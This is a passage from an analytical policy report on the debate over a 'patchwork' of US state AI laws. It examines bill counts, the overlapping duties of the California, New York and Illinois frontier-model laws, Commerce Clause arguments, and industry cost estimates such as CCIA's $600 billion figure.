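The complaint that complying with many different state laws is costly is hard to reconcile with the complaint that California is setting the rules for other states. Companies that follow California's rule everywhere have only one set of rules to follow, and if they instead follow a different rule in each state, California isn't governing the others. Both complaints can be true of the same company only if no state is strictest on everything, so that the company has to combine the strictest parts of several laws.

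The conclusion also leaves open how strict the national policy should be, since a strict federal law would end the patchwork just as well as a lenient one. Some of the burden that opponents attribute to the patchwork comes from regulation itself. A developer that dislikes yearly audits would dislike them just as much if all 50 states required the same audit.

### What the bill counts measure

Opponents usually support the argument by pointing to the number of bills. At a September 2025 hearing of a House Judiciary subcommittee, its chair, Darrell Issa, cited about a thousand pieces of state legislation (*AI at a Crossroads*, 2025). In March 2026 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of 1,200 bills and of 50 states going in 50 directions.

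Counts of state AI bills vary widely. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 1,134 bills in 2025, of which 131, or about 12%, became law. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills, of which 144 became law, also about 12%. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of 589 bills on private-sector AI, up from 86 in 2023. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies' development or use of AI.

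| Source | What it counted | Bills in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI, for the full year | 1,208 |
| CCIA | AI bills through September, including some carried over from 2024 | 1,134 |
| National Conference of State Legislatures | Bills on private-sector AI | 589 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI | 210 |

Most of the gap comes from what each group counts as an AI bill. The total in MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) includes bills on study committees, AI education spending, driverless cars, facial recognition and the right to compute. Opponents cite that total as evidence of overregulation, although right-to-compute bills are meant to protect AI companies from regulation. In the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, which covers just over 1,000 bills, the most common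 subject was the government's own use of AI, with 223 bills.

Some of the gap comes from counting methods. When New York's two chambers introduce matching versions of a bill, MultiState counts two bills but at most one law. The date of the count also matters, since MultiState's total for 2025 rose from 1,136 in November to 1,208 in its final report.

The count for 2026 will be higher. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers in 44 states and Washington, D.C., had introduced more than 800 bills by March 20. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) put the total at more than 1,500 when most legislatures had nearly finished their sessions.

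Close to nine in ten bills fail, and a failed bill imposes no duties, though companies still pay lobbyists and lawyers to follow bills and may start preparing for those most likely to pass. The bills come from Republican states as well as Democratic ones such as California. Consumer Federation of America (2025), which speaks for consumer groups, found that 42% of the year's bills were in states Donald Trump won in 2024, and that Republican-leaning states had signed more of them into law than Democratic-leaning ones.

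### How many of the new laws bind AI developers

MultiState sorted the 144 laws of 2025 by what they require.

| What the law does | Laws |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 |
| Puts duties on private developers or deployers | 28 |
| Imposes no duties, for example by setting up a study group | 27 |
| Puts duties only on government bodies | 22 |

Only about a fifth of the laws therefore regulate how private companies build or use AI. In November, MultiState listed the 26 laws then in that group. Sixteen applied to deployers, and nearly all of these covered a single activity, such as reviewing health insurance claims, setting rents or handling complaints about food delivery. The other ten applied to developers, though some, such as an Oregon law that bars anything nonhuman from using a nurse's title, hardly affect how anyone builds a model.

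At least 11 state laws from 2025 put duties on AI developers, including New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December. Only two of them, RAISE and California's SB 53, set safety rules for frontier models, or about one law for every 600 bills introduced.

The headings in these trackers can also be misleading. The law firm Steptoe's *2025 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists eight of its 32 laws under "Developers", but one of them allows a study of whether data centers raise other customers' electricity costs, and another covers companies that trade in personal data.

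Because laws accumulate, a count from a single year could understate the patchwork. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) reviewed 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 through 2025 and found that only 33, in 12 states, specifically regulated developers or deployers. Hayden concluded that the states were forming a consensus. For the same three years, Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 laws, in 14 states, with direct or indirect consequences for private companies.

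The figure of 33 probably understates a company's legal work. Hayden's memo also counts 69 consumer protection laws in 28 states, and many of them create liability for companies whose AI harms someone. Lawyers for a company that sells nationwide would have to read those too. Several dozen laws over three years is a burden for a small firm, but it is far short of the hundreds of definitions that Thierer described an entrepreneur facing.

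### CCIA's report on 2026

CCIA released its next annual review of state AI legislation on December 1, 2026. The announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), warned that companies face "increasingly fragmented requirements", with definitions, duties and enforcement that vary by state. Its examples include California's new laws on chatbots and digital replicas of people, and the Illinois audit requirement. Megan Stokes, who directs CCIA's state policy work, called a consistent national approach "essential". A year earlier, CCIA (2025) had described an "emerging patchwork", but Stokes had asked only for precise, risk-based and workable legislation.

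The announcement names no two laws that a company can't obey at the same time, and some of the duties it warns about are in bills that had not passed. But it is right that the number of laws is growing. California and New York enacted laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and 14 more states passed such laws or similar ones in 2026, eight of them under full Republican control, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, Engine, which represents startups and wants more consistency, reports that legislators turned from the broad laws that worried business most to narrower rules for particular products and uses.

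### One developer under three frontier laws

The frontier-model laws allow a fairly exact test of the patchwork argument. Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and offers it in California, New York and Illinois. By 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, it will have to follow all three states' laws. The table draws mainly on *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG. Duties are identical if one action satisfies every state, cumulative if the company has to take additional actions but can comply with every law, and incompatible if obeying one law means breaking another.

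| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | How the duties fit together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Identical |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, with risk measures described "in detail" | Yes | Nearly identical |
| Public report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Identical |
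| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Cumulative |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Identical |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | Cumulative |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | Cumulative |

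These duties do not conflict. The company can write one safety plan, with enough detail for New York, and publish it once. The plan can cover the same dangers under all three laws because they share a definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

If someone stole a model's weights and used them in a way that injured people, the company would have 72 hours to notify New York and Illinois and 15 days to notify California. It would probably send all three reports at once. Filing with different agencies, possibly on different forms, would be a small nuisance compared with the cost of investigating the theft.

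Penalties add up across states, because each state could sue a company that published a false statement about its safety plan. The combined maximum in California, Illinois and New York would be $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. The laws also differ in smaller ways. California and Illinois require an internal channel for anonymous warnings from employees, but New York does not. Illinois requires a developer to file a disclosure statement before it operates a frontier model.

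The audit requirement is the largest difference between the laws, but it shows why counting differences can mislead. The auditor checks whether the company follows its safety plan, and the company has only one main plan. If California and New York copied the requirement, one audit could probably cover all three states. The laws would then differ less, but the company would do about the same amount of work.

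The full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the claim that small firms suffer most does not hold here. KPMG says only a few companies meet the thresholds now but thinks the number could rise quickly by 2030.

The patchwork argument was stronger for these laws in 2025. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI*, published that October, compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act as New York's legislature had passed it, and the two differed on definitions, duties and penalties. Governor Hochul negotiated an amendment that removed most of those differences, but *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists the incident deadline and whistleblower rules among those that remain. The differences could grow again, because officials in California and New York are responsible for updating definitions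 as the technology changes, and nothing requires them to make the same updates.

### Chatbots and automated decisions

The argument is stronger for chatbot laws, which can apply to small companies. Under the 2025 laws that MultiState describes, a startup that sells a companion chatbot for anxious people would face different rules in different states. California requires the chatbot to remind children every three hours to take a break. Maine requires a clear notice if customers could mistake it for a person. If it counts as a mental health chatbot, Utah restricts the sale of users' health information and requires labels on advertisements. New Hampshire makes the operator liable for knowingly using it to encourage a child to self-harm.

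The startup could put all of these protections into one product and sell it everywhere, so the duties again add up without conflicting. But it first has to work out which definitions cover its chatbot, and check again whenever another state passes a law. With more than a dozen new laws in 2026, that takes time a small company may not have. Engine's complaint that the inconsistency is more of a problem than any single rule seems fair in this area.

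Employers and lenders face the most varied rules. Connecticut and Minnesota let consumers opt out of some automated profiling, and Connecticut also requires companies to assess the profiling's impact, as Hayden describes. Illinois forbids employers to discriminate through predictive software, including by using zip codes as a stand-in for race. From 2027, Colorado will require an explanation after an unfavorable decision and, where practical, a human review. A bank operating in all four states needs several different procedures, because following the strictest state's law would not satisfy the others.

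The industry is partly responsible for the patchwork. The associations fought the matching bills that sponsors in Colorado and Connecticut wrote in 2024, and R Street attacked the Future of Privacy Forum for helping with a similar effort across many states. The groups can reasonably reply that 50 copies of a bad law would be worse than a patchwork, but this means they object more to what the laws require than to the differences between them.

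### The dormant Commerce Clause

Some opponents argue that the Constitution already forbids parts of the patchwork. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly burden that trade even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. It almost always rules out laws that favor a state's own businesses over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats both alike normally survives unless its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

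Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, made the constitutional case at the House Judiciary Committee hearing. He argued that a state's authority ends at its borders, however large its economy is, and that only the national government should regulate how companies train frontier models. Thierer, who testified at the same hearing, made a closely related argument. He wanted Congress to preempt state frontier rules first because their cost "would outweigh any local benefits", reasoning that is close to the *Pike* test. He has also said that state AI rules should not have effects beyond the state, and he calls the market he wants to protect "interstate algorithmic commerce".

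*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the main obstacle to using this argument in court. California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in very small spaces, or from their offspring, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The producers said California was in effect regulating farms across the country. The Supreme Court unanimously declined to adopt a nearly automatic ban on state laws with such effects. It also dismissed the producers' claim under the *Pike* test by 5 to 4, but the five justices in the majority did not all agree on the reason. Six justices indicated that the test survives.

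Frazier thinks AI is different. He told the subcommittee that a farmer can build new pens for the California market, but that training a second frontier model for one state is "a billion dollar undertaking". A state that regulates training may therefore deny a product to all Americans, which he thinks *Ross* does not permit.

This is a serious argument against a law that controls how companies train models or which ones they may release, such as SB 1047, though it would still have to outweigh the state's interest in preventing mass casualties, a very large local benefit. The argument has little force against the three frontier laws now on the books. They require plans, reports and, in Illinois, audits, all of which a company can provide for the one model it sells everywhere. Before SB 53 became law, Frazier called it the "least bad option" he had seen for regulating AI development and praised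 its protections for whistleblowers.

After *Ross*, a company has to show that a state law's burden is out of proportion to its benefits, which is hard when the main duty is to publish a document. Showing that it changed its practices nationwide because of one state is not enough. xAI argued that Colorado's first AI law regulated business outside the state, but Colorado replaced the law before the court ruled on that claim. Congress can override state laws that affect interstate trade even if courts would uphold them, which helps explain why the groups have put more effort into federal legislation than into lawsuits of this kind.

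### States copy one another

The reply that best fits the frontier laws is that legislatures reduce the patchwork themselves by borrowing from each other. CCIA wrote in its 2025 report that legislators "often borrow or mimic ideas and legislation from other states". Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write that Massachusetts's frontier bill, S. 2630, reproduces California's text. Dunne (2026) goes further in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writing that the California, New York and Illinois laws appear to have been coordinated on purpose.

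*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared six state frontier bills with international rules and an industry proposal. All of them required developers to write a safety plan, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The full-shutdown requirement in SB 1047 did not reappear in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Some free-market writers also accept these shared requirements. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

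Opponents answer that states rarely copy each other's bills exactly. Frontier bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah added plans for protecting children, and Michigan's included an outside audit and looked more like the original RAISE Act. CSIS also found that bills differ in their definitions and scope, and warned that such details have often stopped legislation. The three state laws in force or on the way are similar, but a fourth state could easily pass one that differs.

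Copying another state's law also doesn't help with the Sacramento Effect. At the House hearing, Frazier objected that Americans would have to use AI shaped by state legislators over whom they had no control. That objection would still apply to someone in Ohio, but not to New Yorkers, because their own legislators voted to adopt much of the California text after negotiating changes to it.

### Companies already follow different state laws

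Representative Jamie Raskin of Maryland told the House hearing that "federalism is a patchwork". Companies already deal with different state rules on employment, insurance and privacy. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, testified that states had led the way on data breach notices and website privacy policies. He argued that these laws helped technology companies by making people willing to give them their credit card numbers.

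Thierer instead credits the internet's success to Congress, which in the 1990s passed laws that limited state taxes and regulation online. Both accounts are true but incomplete. American technology companies grew enormously while federal law protected them from some state rules and a growing number of others applied to them. Their success shows that they could withstand some variation in state law, but not whether the federal protection or the state rules mattered more.

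Frazier answered that many startups have no general counsel and nobody who follows public policy, so extra laws may leave them unsure which to obey and their users less safe. Both sides cite dollar estimates of how much this costs startups. His argument is persuasive for chatbots and hiring software, but not for frontier models.

### Congress has not acted

Supporters of state laws also say a patchwork is better than nothing. Raskin said that Congress eventually passed national laws on clean air, clean water and labor standards, but that abolishing the states' laws first would have made no sense. Richards said he could not think of a precedent for eliminating state law on a subject without replacing it.

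Thierer points out that existing laws, such as those on fraud, civil rights and defective products, would still apply to AI. He also cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight as precedents for a moratorium, but neither is very close. The first covered only certain taxes. The second mainly limited what a federal agency could require to protect people on board, and it did not suspend state laws. Issa, who wants a national framework, agreed at the hearing that preemption "without a solution" would not be well received.

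Thierer's strongest support comes from Democratic governors. He has quoted Jared Polis of Colorado, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York, who all worried publicly about differing state rules. Their statements show that concern about a patchwork extends beyond industry. But all three signed state AI laws within the following year, so they evidently thought waiting for Congress was worse.

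### What other states can learn from the differences

Differences between states can also produce evidence. Defenders of state AI laws often quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory for new policies. CSIS says the states have served as laboratories for frontier AI, because the heaviest proposals failed and more modest ones became law, and it wants Congress to build on the results. According to Dunne, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 did so by turning the three states' approach into a federal one.

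Frazier replied that people leave out the end of Brandeis's sentence, which says that the experiment should carry no risk to the rest of the country. Developers don't train a separate model for each state, so California's experiment would include everyone. Representative Kevin Kiley of California added that states are better suited to trying out AI in schools, transportation and their own offices than to regulating what models can do.

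The opponents are right that if every developer follows the strictest rule nationwide, there is no unregulated group for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the rule made models safer. The evidence CSIS describes is also mostly about which bills can pass rather than which laws work.

But states can still answer practical questions without a comparison group. Opponents of the Illinois law said that nobody could audit a frontier developer. From 2028, people will be able to check that claim against published audit summaries, and Congress will be able to read them before deciding whether to require audits nationwide. New York's experience will show whether companies can send a useful incident report within 72 hours, or whether California was wiser to allow 15 days.

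## Estimates of what state AI laws would cost

In 2025, opponents of state AI laws began estimating the laws' cost in dollars. The figures range from $10,000 a year for one small company to $600 billion for the federal government. Some estimate what companies would spend on compliance, and others project how much output or tax revenue the country would lose. Most concern high-risk AI bills, and none isolates the cost of a frontier-model law.

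### Virginia's HB 2094

The $290 million figure that Chamber of Progress cited against HB 2094 comes from its February 2025 analysis. In Cardinal News, Kovacevich wrote that Virginia's "AI stakeholders" would pay this sum and that each model update would add to it. CIO Dive reported it as a cost to the state's "AI innovators". Neither article gives the number of companies, the cost of each task or the period covered, so readers could not check the calculation from them alone.

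An official estimate that California commissioned for its draft rules on risk assessments and automated decisions gives a rough check on whether the $290 million figure is plausible. It put the first-year cost at $28,600 to $39,600 per company, as Rinehart reported in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). At that price, $290 million would pay for compliance at roughly 7,300 to 10,100 companies. The California privacy law behind those rules covers about 52,000 businesses, and Virginia has a bit more than a fifth of California's population, so a law with the same reach might cover 11,000 or 12,000 businesses there.

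The $290 million estimate is therefore believable as a first-year cost if most midsize and large companies in Virginia used AI for decisions about jobs, loans and the like. It is much less believable as a cost to AI developers alone, since Kovacevich valued the state's whole AI sector at $1.71 billion, and $290 million is 17% of that.

Chamber of Progress's estimate was probably too high if it multiplied a cost per assessment by the number of AI systems. HB 2094 required an assessment before a company first used a system and before a significant update, but not every year, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that one assessment could cover several comparable systems, and that companies following a recognized standard, such as the federal government's AI risk framework, would be presumed to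 comply with the duty to manage risk. Companies that already followed such a standard would have had less new work.

Two legal summaries from March 28, 2025, give a much lower number. National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025) attributes an estimate of "nearly $30 million" to unnamed "industry analysts". National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) presents the same amount as fact, between two sentences about Governor Youngkin's reasons. A reader could easily think that he had used the figure, but his veto message contains no dollar figure.

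The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, since a tenth of $290 million is $29 million, or "nearly $30 million". The two summaries share most of a sentence, so one probably drew on the other and they should not count as two sources.

Two other figures circulated while the bill was pending. One came from *Virginia Bill Could Cripple AI Innovation, Putting U.S. Behind China, Warns VIPP* (2025), a press release from the Virginia Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that opposed the bill. The other came from the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025), which R Street cited in its testimony.

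| Source | Figure | What it measures | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | $290 million | Compliance by an undefined group of companies | None in the op-ed |
| Virginia Institute for Public Policy | $10,000 to $500,000 a year for small businesses; possibly over $10 million for large corporations | Compliance by one company | None |
| Virginia Department of Planning and Budget | $425,475 a year from fiscal 2027 | Enforcement by the state | Two assistant attorneys general and one senior paralegal or investigator |

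The institute's cost range for small businesses is so wide that almost any outcome would fall within it. Its press release also warned of "devastating consequences" for data centers and cited their 74,000 jobs, but HB 2094 regulated AI used in decisions about people and did not regulate data centers. The state's figure is the easiest to check but also the narrowest, since it covers only a minimum staff for the attorney general's office and leaves out what companies would spend.

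### What small businesses told the U.S. Chamber

When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Youngkin to veto the bill, it complained that nobody had properly analyzed the effects on smaller businesses. It gave no cost estimate of its own and relied on surveys instead. In one survey, almost three-quarters of small businesses said that limiting their access to AI would harm their growth.

That November, the Chamber reported that 65% of small businesses were concerned about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws (Crenshaw and Richards, 2025). If they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California, a third would scale down their use of AI and another fifth would be less likely to use it at all.

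These answers are reasonable evidence that owners are worried, and worry alone can slow adoption. But they don't show what compliance costs, or even whether the laws apply to the respondents. The Chamber wrote in its letter that 98% of small businesses use tools that are "in some way AI-enabled," a phrase broad enough to include spam filters and spell checkers. Colorado's 2024 law did not treat those uses as consequential decisions.

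Crenshaw and Richards also wrote that new California rules would cost the state's small businesses nearly $16,000 a year each, and that 29.2 million small businesses elsewhere would face significant costs if they wanted to operate in every market. Their example was a coffee shop owner. But California's privacy law covers very few coffee shops, because it generally applies only to companies that have more than about $26 million in yearly revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling data.

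The $16,000 also covers privacy and cybersecurity requirements. In California's official first-year estimate, cybersecurity audits made up almost 60% of the total, while risk assessments and automated decisions together made up about 30%, so most of the $16,000 is probably not a cost of regulating AI.

### How one assumption became 713,000 lost jobs

Crenshaw and Richards' national figures build on *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a study of Colorado's 2024 AI law for the Common Sense Institute, a think tank that promotes free enterprise. Young and colleagues used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, to simulate a 1% increase in production costs in six industries, including finance and health care. They estimated that Colorado would have about 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less output in 2030.

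Young and colleagues assumed the 1% figure, partly because they had little data, and called it "highly conservative". But at 1%, a hospital with $500 million in yearly costs would spend $5 million a year on compliance, more than a hundred times California's official first-year figure per company. California's figure is an average and surely too low for a hospital, but probably not by a factor of a hundred.

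The study's results for AI developers depend even more on the chosen input. Young and colleagues used research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which had found a drop of at least 17% in venture capital deals. Applying that drop to venture investment in Colorado, they estimated a loss of 328 jobs in 2030. Using a 39.6% drop, the figure for the amount raised per deal, they estimated a loss of 764. They then cut the whole technology sector's contribution to growth by about 40% and got a loss of 30,359 jobs, the figure they put first in their summary. But the European research had measured venture funding, not the size of the technology sector.

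Crenshaw and Richards of the Chamber added that the institute "projects" a 1% decline in Colorado's productivity, which on a national scale could cost 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. The 1% was an assumption, not a projection. Young and colleagues took it from earlier work they were reviewing by the James Madison Institute, one of the Florida groups that NetChoice has funded, and tried it out on Colorado. They also explained that it meant slower productivity growth rather than a decline.

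The results also conflict. The James Madison Institute calculated a loss of $38 billion a year for Florida, nearly 2% of the state's output. The Chamber's estimate for the whole country is $53.7 billion, about 0.15% of national output. Florida has about 6% of the US economy, so it could hardly account for 70% of the national loss, and at least one of the two models must be badly wrong.

### The $600 billion from preemption

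The largest estimate comes from Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Wagener argued that preemption would improve the federal budget by that amount from 2026 through 2035. He suggested that the money could pay for a $2,500 check to every adult citizen. Nearly all of it, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue, which he calculated in four steps:

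1. AI raises productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.
2. The Congressional Budget Office expects GDP of about $43.9 trillion that year, so the gain is $659 billion.
3. The federal government usually collects 17.3% of GDP, which gives $114 billion in extra revenue for 2035.
4. The gain builds up evenly from 2026, so the yearly amounts add up to $561 billion.

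The other $39 billion comes from cheaper federal contracting. Wagener expected the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. He assumed that preemption would raise AI adoption among contractors by 20% and that workers with AI are 15% more productive. Multiplying the two gives a 3% saving, or $39 billion, if competition forces contractors to pass the full saving on to the government.

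That multiplication is correct only if "20%" means that an extra 20 of every 100 workers start using AI. If 40 of every 100 would use it anyway, a 20% increase adds only eight workers. The saving is then 1.2%, or about $16 billion.

The first step has a more serious problem. The 1.5% comes from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), which compares an economy with AI to one without it and does not include state laws in the comparison. By counting the whole 1.5% as a benefit of preemption, Wagener in effect assumed that AI would add nothing to GDP through 2035 if states kept their laws. He argued for a smaller effect, writing that adoption would "likely slow significantly" without preemption, and his contracting estimate assumes a difference of only 20%.

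The total depends almost entirely on this choice. The table keeps the $39 billion fixed and assumes that revenue rises in proportion to the share of AI's gain that preemption makes possible.

| Share of AI's gain due to preemption | Extra revenue | Total with contracting |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as CCIA assumed | $561 billion | $600 billion |
| 50% | $281 billion | $320 billion |
| 20%, as in CCIA's contracting estimate | $112 billion | $151 billion |
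| 5% | $28 billion | $67 billion |

Even 20% may be too high, because only about a fifth of the AI laws that states passed in 2025 put duties on private companies, and a ban on deepfakes or a safety plan for frontier models seems unlikely to stop an accountant from using a chatbot. Arnon also estimated, in what he called a very preliminary analysis, that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. CCIA's estimate for preemption alone is 50% higher than that.

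Wagener called his estimate conservative because he used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's economic effect. The other three, from Vanguard, Goldman Sachs and McKinsey, were four to eight times as high. AI may well add more than 1.5%, since Arnon's model leaves out new products and any speedup in innovation. But a legislator deciding on preemption needs to know what share of the gain state laws would prevent, and a higher forecast doesn't help estimate that share. Any federal rules that replaced the state laws would also have compliance costs, which Wagener did not subtract.

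Wagener's total had been much smaller six months earlier, when CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion, with $65 billion from contracting and $204 billion from taxes. The tax estimate more than doubled by November, mainly because Wagener changed the method. In May he had counted the same $120 billion of extra GDP every year, even though faster growth compounds. The November version corrected this by letting the gain accumulate, but both versions attribute all the economic growth from AI to preemption.

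CFO Dive covered CCIA's cost estimate within days of its release and noted that CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. A year later, Broadband Breakfast was still citing the estimate in its coverage of the preemption debate, with the warning that it rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

### California's official estimate

California's official estimate is the most useful outside benchmark because its economists worked for the state rather than a trade group and showed their inputs. After talking with people in the industry, they estimated that a company's first risk assessments would take 120 hours, costing $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. Changing software to meet the rules on automated decisions would take a programmer 240 to 360 hours and cost $21,874 to $32,810.

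First-year costs across the state were estimated at $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for automated decisions, falling to between 15% and 30% of the first-year level in later years.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the official numbers are too low, and his two objections are fair. The statewide totals average three scenarios, and in two of them only a quarter or half of the businesses have to comply. Small firms may also have to hire outside consultants, who cost more than staff. At $148 an hour, the risk assessment would cost $17,760.

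Rinehart's other evidence is weaker. He asked three AI chatbots to act as compliance officers, and two of them estimated 400 to 580 hours for the risk assessment, but a chatbot's guess doesn't show what companies pay. His ten-year totals also appear to be about ten times too high. He gives $4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments, but his annual figures of $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine add up to between $490 million and $770 million.

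Official estimates can be too low or too high. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates. By Rinehart's account, it found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Research on privacy law gives the opponents some support, because it shows that broad rules can discourage new companies. Besides the drop in European venture capital deals, the studies that Young and colleagues reviewed found that the number of new mobile apps fell by half after the GDPR took effect. But the GDPR covers nearly every organization that handles personal data, so its effects are closer to an upper limit for a law on high-risk AI than to a forecast.

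AI may also make compliance cheaper. *Automated Compliance* (2026) argues that AI will take over some of the paperwork and proposes that lawmakers delay certain duties until it can, which would especially help startups. The paper concedes that rules can stay costly even then. The industry's estimates leave out these possible savings. Wagener assumed that AI makes lawyers and consultants 15% more productive, but not when they are working on compliance.

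### Frontier-model laws and the value of avoided harm

For frontier-model laws, the closest comparison is a rule the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. The U.S. Chamber, TechNet and CCIA all called this estimate far too low. A payments executive whom Rinehart cites put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company.

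Even the highest of these figures is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. That figure excludes the cost of outside audits, which Illinois will require, and of any delay in releasing a model. Still, reporting duties alone are unlikely to be a serious financial burden for the companies covered.

None of the groups' estimates subtracts the value of the harm a law might prevent, even though preventing harm is the reason for the laws. Counting only costs would make any safety rule look like a loss, including rules on seat belts and food inspection. Young and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly left out effects on consumers, though they add that residents "surely" will bear costs too.

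The benefits are hard to measure, but a break-even calculation can show how large they would need to be. Suppose that being turned down by biased hiring software costs an applicant $10,000 in lost pay. If HB 2094 had cost companies $290 million, it would have had to prevent 29,000 such rejections to break even. It is uncertain whether the bill would have prevented that many, partly because existing law already bans discrimination in hiring and prevents some of it.

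The same method works for frontier models. If 15 developers each spent $815,500 a year on reporting, the total would be about $12 million. The rule would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1.2 percentage points, or the chance of a $100 billion disaster by about one in 8,000. Nobody knows whether publishing a safety plan reduces the risk by that much.

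## Advertising and messages to the public

Few voters read committee letters or cost estimates, so opponents of state AI laws also use press statements, petitions and advertisements. Their position changes little from one audience to the next, though their reasons vary much more. They want states to rely mainly on existing laws and Congress to set one national policy.

### Fairness, free speech and "woke AI"

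Two groups opposed Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI for nearly opposite reasons. Chamber of Progress (2024) told a committee of the Democratic-controlled legislature in April that the sponsor was right to worry about civil rights, but that "focusing exclusively on AI systems ignores offline discrimination". It wanted stronger civil rights laws instead.

The R Street Institute told conservatives that Colorado's law was too concerned with discrimination. R Street's Adam Thierer warned of a "woke AI train" that was "steaming full speed ahead in the States", Pluribus News reported. In July 2025 R Street called Colorado's law and similar bills "DEI-inspired", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion programs, and urged Congress to preempt them. David Sacks, the White House adviser, made the same charge in Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*.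 But R Street also criticized President Trump's order against "woke AI" in federal contracts, because officials would have to decide what counts as bias.

NetChoice's message is about free enterprise and free speech. In a press release on New York's RAISE Act, it said the bill would "harm economic competitiveness and undermine free expression".

These groups can honestly give different reasons because their philosophies differ. But Chamber of Progress and R Street agree much more on stopping Colorado's law than on what should replace it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organizations, asked House Democrats for mandatory bias testing and no preemption. It also wants Congress to write into law that a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. Chamber of Progress has proposed strengthening civil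 rights law, which this change would do, but R Street would probably criticize the change as woke.

The "woke AI" message also has little to do with the frontier-model laws, which concern catastrophic risks rather than discrimination. Even for high-risk AI bills, the message's supporters sometimes rely on a poor comparison. R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, which Thierer co-wrote, likens the bills to punishing a library because a bigot borrowed its books. The comparison works fairly well for a chatbot that answers questions but badly for hiring software, because the software itself ranks the applicants.

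### China and Europe

One theme that works with almost any audience is that state laws will help China. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run the pro-industry political group Leading the Future, said that laws like the RAISE Act would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership", according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*.

This worry is reasonable for a law that delays or blocks new models. It is much less convincing for laws that mainly require safety plans and incident reports, which cost a large developer very little compared with its revenue. Some of the duties might help against China. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models from theft, and the RAISE Act requires them to report some thefts to the state.

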